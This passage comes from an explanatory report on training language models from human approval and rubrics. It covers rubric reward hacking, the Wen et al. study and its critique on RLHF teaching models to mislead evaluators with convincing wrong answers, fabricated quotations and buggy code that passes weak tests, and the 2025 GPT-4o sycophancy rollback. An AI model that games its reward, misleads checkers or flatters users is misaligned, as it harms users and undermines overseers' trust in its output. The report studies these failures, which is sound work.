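Only the checklist method improved the starting model on all five benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey exact instructions about format, the model followed every instruction in 72.6% of requests after checklist training, compared with 72.5% before. After training with the reward models, the figures were 68.0% and 70.2%. However, one of the reward models did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation using win rates. Each training signal seems to have worked best on the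 tests most similar to it.

Models can exploit rubrics too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical questions, using a judge that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 92% of criteria. The panel then compared answers from before and after training. It preferred the later answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but the earlier ones on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, the later answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

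The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, so the model learned to mention more. It is much easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could be wrong. Judges who compared the answers as a whole detected a loss of accuracy that the rubric had missed. The lawyers' preference for longer work might have suggested the opposite result, but these judges were models, and the researchers had asked them to rate correctness and conciseness separately.

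Training on rubrics doesn't always produce longer answers. In one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-written criteria made the average answer a third shorter and raised its rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795. The model improved most on criteria about style and format, and still failed some of the factual ones.

A rubric's usefulness also depends on who writes it and what they work from. In *RubricBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that rubrics written by models guide judges much less well than rubrics written by people. Gunjal and colleagues got equally good training results from both, but only when the model writing the rubric had a reference answer. Legal advice often has no single reference answer. Another way to improve a rubric is to remove bad criteria. The method in *RAR^2* (2026) has a judge check each criterion several times and drops those with unreliable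 verdicts, which improved results on three benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues trained no model, so their results don't show whether lawyers' choices or rubric scores would make the better training signal. They suggest fitting a reward model to each and comparing the two on new tasks. Both models would start with a clear weakness, because the choices favor longer answers and most of the criterion scores don't distinguish between levels at all.

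### LegalBench2: ranking answers by several lawyers' choices

Some legal tasks have a definite answer, such as reciting statutes and finding errors of legal knowledge, both of which are included in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test for reward models. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) focuses on work where answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and experts can reasonably disagree about which is better. It covers areas such as litigation, arbitration and civil legal aid. For each task, several expert attorneys compare answers in pairs, and the benchmark ranks the answers by their choices.

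The project page for LegalBench V2 gives an example with two summaries of a court ruling. The first states the holding accurately, but only after two paragraphs of procedural history, and it leaves out the limits the court placed on its reasoning. The second begins with the holding and identifies the fact limiting its scope. Both would pass a simple check for false statements, but an experienced litigator would presumably choose the second, partly because it is clearer and partly because a lawyer who relied on the first might apply the ruling to a case it doesn't cover.

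The project also asks contributors for pairs of answers written by attorneys, which would avoid JudgmentBench's reliance on levels set by a prompt. Its main purpose is to test model judges by how well they predict attorneys' choices. Guha also proposes separate rankings for individual attorneys, which would preserve disagreements that a pooled ranking hides, and suggests using judges that pass the test to train other models. A judge could pass by learning what attorneys know about good legal work or by learning any preference for length that the attorneys share.

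## Does training on human approval teach a model to mislead?

A language model trained on human choices can raise its score by giving better answers, or by giving answers that only look better to the judges. The over-optimised Reddit summaries were so odd that any reader would have rejected them. Wrong answers that people approve of are a more serious problem, because a developer who checks the model by asking people will think it has improved.

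In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns to mislead under ordinary training on human approval, without any instruction or example that encourages deception, and concluded that it does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found faults that put this conclusion in doubt.

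### True, human and training rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards:

- The true reward is whether an output is correct. Finding out may take several experts and unlimited time.
- The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges the output to be correct.
- The training reward is an automatic stand-in for the human reward, such as a reward model's score, and is cheap enough to use on every output during training.

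In their work on over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues studied the gap between the training reward and the judge it imitates. Wen and colleagues focused more on the gap between the human reward and the true one. If confident rhetoric misleads people, training on their choices produces more of it, which misleads them too. Misleading people is harder than exploiting a reward model, because the language model never trains on the evaluators' own verdicts, so whatever raises its score must also persuade people.

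### The two tasks and the people who checked them

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model had to pick one of two answers, the correct one or the most tempting wrong one, and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult problems with 34 tests each on average. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

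Wen and colleagues first trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, to imitate good examples. They then applied reinforcement learning, with two rewards for the reading task and one for programming.

| Task | Training reward | Built on paired choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | Reward model fitted to 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena | Yes |
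| Reading, task-specific | Reward model fitted to human verdicts on single answers, from Khan and colleagues' debate study | No |
| Programming | 1 if the program passes the two easiest tests, otherwise 0 | No |

The programming reward, which uses two tests, resembles how people judged programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts. The correlation between evaluators' verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49.

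Thirty-five people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, checked the reading answers. They had the passage and three minutes per answer. Reading a whole passage takes about 15 minutes, so they could only search it. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering checked the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups had passed a trial round and earned more for correct verdicts. In the reading task, a correct verdict paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50.

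The evaluators saw one output at a time, without knowing whether it came from the starting model or the trained one. They rated their confidence that it was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Each verdict was a yes or no on a single output, so the study doesn't measure how often people pick the correct answer from a pair.

### More approval, and more mistakes

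| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | False positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments while correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, the only one built on paired choices, correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points.

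The published figures show where the extra approval in that experiment went. Evaluators make two kinds of mistake, approving a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Adding the approval rate to the error rate therefore counts approved wrong answers twice and every right answer once. Subtracting the correct answers and halving the rest gives the share of outputs that were wrong but approved, which rose by

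(9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points

Nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval consisted of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, using only questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong. This way, the rate couldn't rise just because the trained model failed on different questions. Each experiment had roughly 100 such questions, enough that increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

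After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged its answers 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. They made these errors even though they had the passage and a financial incentive to be right.

Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain these results. The evaluators weren't careless either. In the reading task they used their full three minutes with both models, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

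Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward for comparison, and had people check a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the other rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong outputs more convincing.

### A wrong answer that seems logical

One question in the reading task was how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones. Open access means anyone can read an article for free. The correct answer was that hybrid journals contain some free articles and some that readers must pay for. The wrong answer was that hybrid journals use "green" open access while full ones use "gold".

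*Open Access* (Suber, 2012) defines gold as open access through journals, whatever their business model, and green as open access through repositories, which are online archives of research. A free article in a hybrid journal is therefore gold, just like one in a full open-access journal.

Both models chose the wrong answer. The starting model argued that hybrid journals are a mix of gold and green. An evaluator rejected this, pointing out that if hybrid journals use both, the colours can't be the difference.

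The trained model's argument was tidier: hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article free, so they use green open access, while full journals only let authors pay to make an article free, so they use gold. Both inferences start from the fact that authors pay, but one ends at green and the other at gold, without a reason for either. Definitions of green and gold would have exposed the mistake. An evaluator said they would need those definitions to be certain, but found the logic reasonable and approved the answer with 75% confidence.

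If a judge had to choose between these two arguments, the trained model's would probably win, although both support the same wrong answer.

In other cases, the trained model made up quotations or took real ones out of context. The starting model did this too, but evaluators more often noticed that its quotations didn't support its answer.

### A wrong program that passes five tests

In one programming problem, a cinema ticket costs 25 rubles, and each person in the queue has a single note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The clerk starts with no money and has to serve people in order. The program must print YES if the clerk can give everyone the right change, and NO otherwise.

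A correct program keeps count of the 25s and 50s in the till. Someone who pays with a 50 is owed a 25. Someone who pays with a 100 is owed 75, either as a 50 and a 25 or as three 25s. The trained model's program doesn't count the 50s. When someone pays with a 100, it takes one note off its count of 25s and looks at what the previous one or two people paid with. Tracing the code by hand for a few short queues gives these results:

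| Notes, in order | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 25 | NO | NO |
| 25, 25, 50 | YES | YES |
| 25, 25, 50, 100 | YES | YES |
| 25, 100 | NO | YES |
| 25, 50, 25, 100 | YES | NO |

In the fourth queue, the clerk has a single 25-ruble note and owes 75 rubles. Two people are enough to reveal the mistake, but the program passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

The starting model's program was also wrong, and the evaluator spotted it quickly. The code looks one or two places back in the queue even for the first person, which Wen and colleagues say would make it crash. Python instead counts backwards from the end of the list, so the program runs but gives wrong answers. For the queue 50, 25, it wrongly prints YES. The evaluator's verdict was correct, but the reason for it wasn't quite right, which suggests that people under time pressure rely on familiar warning signs.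 The trained model's program had no line that looked back in the queue like this.

The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job). In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests, but its error was in a helper function, where evaluators could easily find it.

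Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. Perhaps a model that has only learned to pass easy tests has no internal signal that distinguishes its wrong programs from its right ones.

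### The model had seen only the start of each story

Chandna and colleagues set out to extend this work by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They re-ran the reading experiment with the general reward model and at first saw the same pattern, with the reward model's score rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But a trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had published answered B 88.5% of the time. If A and B are correct equally often, always giving the same letter is right half the time, which is about how accurate the original trained model was.

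This behaviour arose because the code cut off each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples, so the trained model usually had to guess. GPT-4o seems a reasonable judge of this, since it answered over 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

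The reward model couldn't penalize a wrong guess because it wasn't given the story, only the question, the two possible answers, and the model's answer with its argument. Without the story, it couldn't tell an invented quotation from a real one. The trained model also nearly always gave the same letter, so its attempts at a question almost never differed in their answer, and the reward could usually favor one attempt over another only for its argument.

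Training in this setup therefore rewarded answers almost entirely for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues think most developers would treat the missing text as a serious bug and fix it before training. They place the study among those that set out to produce misleading behaviour, the kind of work Wen and colleagues had contrasted with their own.

However, the model may still have been able to learn which answers tend to be right from the shortened stories. In the comparison run with the true reward, correctness on the reading task rose, and that run probably used the same shortened stories. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time without seeing any of the story. The information missing from the reward model may therefore have done more harm than the information missing from the model being trained.

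### What happened with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the trained model and the reward model the full story. Llama 2 can't process texts that long, so they switched to the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. They based the reward model's instructions on Khan and colleagues' debates, in which marks show whether each quotation appears in the story.

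With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward model's score also rose, so higher scores now accompanied more correct answers.

The newer model or the new instructions could have caused the improvement, so Chandna and colleagues did another run that kept both but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain evidently required the full story.

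Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising score with falling accuracy, and their summary attributes it entirely to the missing information. This run also complicates that explanation. When they removed the information again, accuracy did not fall as it had before, so the older model or the older instructions must have contributed to the original decline. They reasonably say the original result looks fragile, since it disappeared after modest changes.

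Wen and colleagues, though, were mainly worried about approval rising without a matching rise in correctness, and the decline in the original experiment was only 1.8 points. A model that stays near chance while its score goes up could mislead people just as much as one that gets slightly worse. Nobody showed the outputs of this run to evaluators, so we don't know whether they would mislead people.

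### Faults in the programming experiment

The programming code had similar but less severe limits. The trained model saw at most 384 tokens of each problem. This cut off about 30% of the descriptions in one check, while Chandna and colleagues report about 35% in their summary. The model's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, and some of the sample solutions are longer than that.

These limits might explain some of the unreadable code. A program that runs out of space scores nothing, which favors dense code, and a model that has seen only part of a problem might add complicated code to cover cases it can't rule out. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect, and they didn't re-run the experiment.

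The programming result is therefore better supported than the reading results. It is also the least like paired choice, because the reward came from two easy tests rather than from anyone's preference. It shows that training a model to pass a weak check can produce programs that get past people who use similar checks. A developer could reduce the problem by adding harder tests, but a legal memo can't be tested that way.

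### The reply from Wen and colleagues

In a reply included in the version of Chandna and colleagues' article on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately limited the reward model's information. They argue that people with little time can't check a long source text for every answer, so a reward model without the text imitates realistic supervision. They note that judges in earlier debate studies hadn't seen the source texts either. They add that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the largest labs may have to do the same.

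They also deny that they produced the deception on purpose. They never told the model to deceive, gave it deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that using a reward the model can exploit doesn't make the result intentional, since every reward based on human preference has weaknesses. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line elsewhere.

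This reply is partly convincing, because judges often do know less than the model they are judging, which is one of the main reasons to worry about human approval as a training signal. But that justifies withholding the story only from the judge, not from the model that has to answer the question. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the models had read the story, and a program verified their quotations for the judges. When the model hasn't read the story and no program verifies its quotations, a reward model can assess little except how the argument sounds.

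Chandna and colleagues also object that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention these limits. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the list for the trained model also omits the story, although that model received the start of each one, so a reader could not have worked out what each model received.

### How much of the result survives

Chandna and colleagues ran no human study and re-ran only one of the three experiments. Their academic budget was small, and each run with full stories took about three days on eight high-end GPUs. They didn't test the task-specific reward model, though it had the same problem of not being given the story.

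People approved far more of the trained models' wrong outputs than of the starting models', and the faults in the training code don't undermine that finding. They do affect how it should be explained. The study shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its training reward can't detect errors, but not that ordinary RLHF, with a properly informed model and reward model, has this effect.

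The corrected run doesn't show that the effect disappears, either. The model with the full story still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody measured how many of those would fool people. Suppose its wrong answers became as convincing as in the original experiment, where the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, when 51% of its answers were wrong, people would wrongly approve 0.51 × 46.7% = 24% of all its answers, and after training, 0.28 × 70.2% = 20%. The model would mislead people slightly less often overall, but each wrong answer would be more likely to convince them.

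Paired choices might also give a different result from yes-or-no verdicts. A judge who saw the argument for the correct answer about hybrid journals next to the one about green and gold might have noticed the problem, just as Khan and colleagues' judges did better when each answer had a defender. When both answers are wrong, comparing them doesn't help in this way, and the judge picks the more persuasive one.

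Other studies make the general risk plausible. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace test set, it also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). The setup is closer to ordinary assistant training than an experiment with missing stories, but the study measured how the model writes, not whether people believed something false as a result.

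*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) covers the extreme case, in which a model's reward depends only on how far it changes a listener's belief. After 100 training steps with a stubborn listener, the model made up more than six claims per game, up from about one. The listeners appear to have been simulated. No sensible developer would train an assistant on persuasion alone, but a reward model that can't check facts may come close to rewarding only persuasion.

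Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in real products, after companies trained models on users' reactions rather than the judgements of hired evaluators.

Evaluators may be misled less often if they see the case against an answer as well as the case for it. In a human study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. People accepted more answers when a model explained them. False trust was especially high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when it gave both merits and faults. The trained model in the reading task wrote only supporting explanations.

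## GPT-4o's flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Approval from ordinary users asking their own questions had helped shape the update, whereas Wen and colleagues had studied misleading answers with hired evaluators.

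OpenAI published two accounts of the update within about a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short and attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training, the tests and the decision to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

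### How users' thumbs entered the training

OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals at once. Some concern whether answers are correct or safe, others concern whether users like them, and the company decides how much each counts. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers.

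Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. The accounts don't include the weight of each signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

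A made-up example shows how such a balance can tip. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals. The last column uses the formula for the optimally trained model, with β = 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start.

| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer's lead in total reward | Trained model gives the frank answer |
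|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.39 | 98% |
| 30% | 0.17 | 85% |
| 50% | −0.05 | 38% |
| 70% | −0.27 | 6% |

Neither signal changes from row to row. Only the weights do, and they turn a mostly frank model into a mostly flattering one.

Unlike a judge choosing between two answers, a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has seen only one and has no franker answer to compare it with. Users get no pay, training or guidelines, and they decide whether to click. When an answer flatters them, they also have more reason to enjoy the praise than a paid judge comparing two comments on a stranger's business plan. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up may only mean that the user liked the answer.

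### What the tests showed and what the testers noticed

OpenAI first tested the new model on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version. In such tests the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

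The trial was a poor check on the training because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If those ratings favor flattery, a model trained on them will do well in a test that counts them.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, in what it calls "vibe checks". These testers know the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Some said the updated model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

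Employees described a stronger and more specific warning than OpenAI did. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if these worries never reached the formal test results.

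OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against its testers' unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The testers were specialists in how a chatbot should behave, not in law or medicine. They probably had an advantage over users because they looked at the model's manner as a whole. A user who gets a pleasant compliment has little reason to click thumbs-down, and it takes several conversations to notice that the model compliments everything.

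One incident doesn't show that experts' unease is generally a better guide than users' approval. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers disliked updates that turned out fine. If they objected to half of all updates, it would be easier to understand why the company overruled them.

### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

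Users in the trial had liked the model that the public complained about. The users who complained loudest may not be typical, and people who posted their conversations could see that others were getting the same praise. OpenAI's explanation is that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, released in late March, was also sycophantic, though OpenAI described it as more balanced. They report that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If the problem began before the April update, the reward that OpenAI added in that update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can't fully explain it.

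### Why a reward model learns to agree

Research published 18 months earlier had pointed to the risk. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants of the time. In one example, they asked Claude 2 to comment on a correct argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. Claude 2 called the argument strong and accurate when the user claimed to like it, but said it rested on a flawed premise when the user claimed to dislike it.

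To see whether human choices encourage such behaviour, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature got a value of 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did and 0 if they were equal. A logistic regression then found the feature weights that best predicted the crowdworkers' choices.

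The regression predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, although an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. The crowdworkers also favored truthful answers.

No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views would win at most about 56% of the time if the two were otherwise equal. Training can magnify this small advantage. A 56% chance corresponds to a gap of 0.24 in Bradley-Terry scores. With β at 0.1, the optimally trained model would give the agreeable answer 92% of the time. If truthfulness had the same weight as agreement, an answer that agreed with the user's mistake would score as high as one that corrected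 it.

The measured effects of training were more mixed. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, it became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat users' mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, some kinds of sycophancy declined. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed.

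### Flattering answers against correct ones

Sharma and colleagues also compared flattering answers with correct ones. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" among the hardest. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The flattering answer agreed with the user and argued the case well, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick it from 4,096 drafts.

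The reward model for Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers without internet access then compared each flattering answer with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Better explanations therefore help, but they don't fully make up for a judge's lack of knowledge.

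Sharma and colleagues expected the crowdworkers to choose more reliably because the misconception was someone else's. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs up or down often holds the belief in question. The test also has weaknesses, since GPT-4 wrote about half of the misconceptions and some of the hardest are debatable, such as the claim that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss.

The reward model's preference mattered when it had many answers to choose from. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. About 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge that always preferred the truth chose.

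### How much of the blame belongs to human choices

Two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on how far people's choices explain sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly each answer in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user. The datasets were HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues also used; Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by website users on answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries.

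| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less | More agreeable answer won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

People often had good reason to prefer agreement, because the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, chosen answers were about 14 points more agreeable than rejected ones in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter, but add that a model could still learn from such data that agreement itself earns a reward.

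Their results for mistaken claims about morals or relationships fit OpenAI's explanation better. The margin in favor of agreeing with such claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena, which had by far the largest margin, also has the voters most like ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of small open models, using three benchmarks. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the scores had reached at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

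One large increase came later, when the OLMo 3 model's agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage of reinforcement learning with checked answers. Rewarding correct answers to maths or coding problems evidently doesn't stop a model from echoing its user's opinions on other subjects.

These results make it less likely that paired choices are the main source of sycophancy in general. They are weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the study didn't test a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other models may also have written some of the example answers, and if those models had learned to flatter from human choices, the flattery would appear to come from the examples. Evidence on the earliest stage of training also conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier finding of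 sycophancy in models trained only to predict text did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

### Whether people still prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who talked to the endorsing model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more likely to want to use it again.

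Warmth doesn't seem to explain this. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the answer sounded friendly or machine-like, which had no significant effect on the quality ratings. But the answers either endorsed or disapproved, with nothing in between, and each participant rated only one kind. Someone who saw both side by side might choose differently. Participants often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", so some apparently took agreement for an independent opinion.

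In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the newer GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. They tested each version on general knowledge and on questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

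| Instructions | Knowledge questions right | Right after pressure from the user | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Be mildly flattering | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Be strongly flattering | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version and found it less respectful, but they approved of extra flattery no more than of the model's default behaviour. A developer could probably remove the most extreme flattery without losing users' approval, but might lose some by making the model as frank as the accuracy-first version.

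The participants discussed opinions, and the accuracy figures come from other tasks, so the participants weren't knowingly preferring wrong answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, not just its readiness to agree.

Newer models still flatter by default. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of two-option questions, where a model that ignored the user would agree about half the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. OpenAI had earlier suspected that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

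Sycophancy rankings of models depend heavily on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of whether models give in to users about facts, and the least sycophantic on a test of whether they protect users' self-image.

### What OpenAI changed

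After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, even when trials with users look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In its shorter account, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

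Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given seconds after reading an answer, but it is still a form of approval. Someone who never learns that the advice was wrong can stay satisfied for years. The promise to let testers' concerns stop a release addresses the April mistake more directly. That promise would be tested if users preferred an update that the testers disliked.

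GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them, and that users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". That month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.
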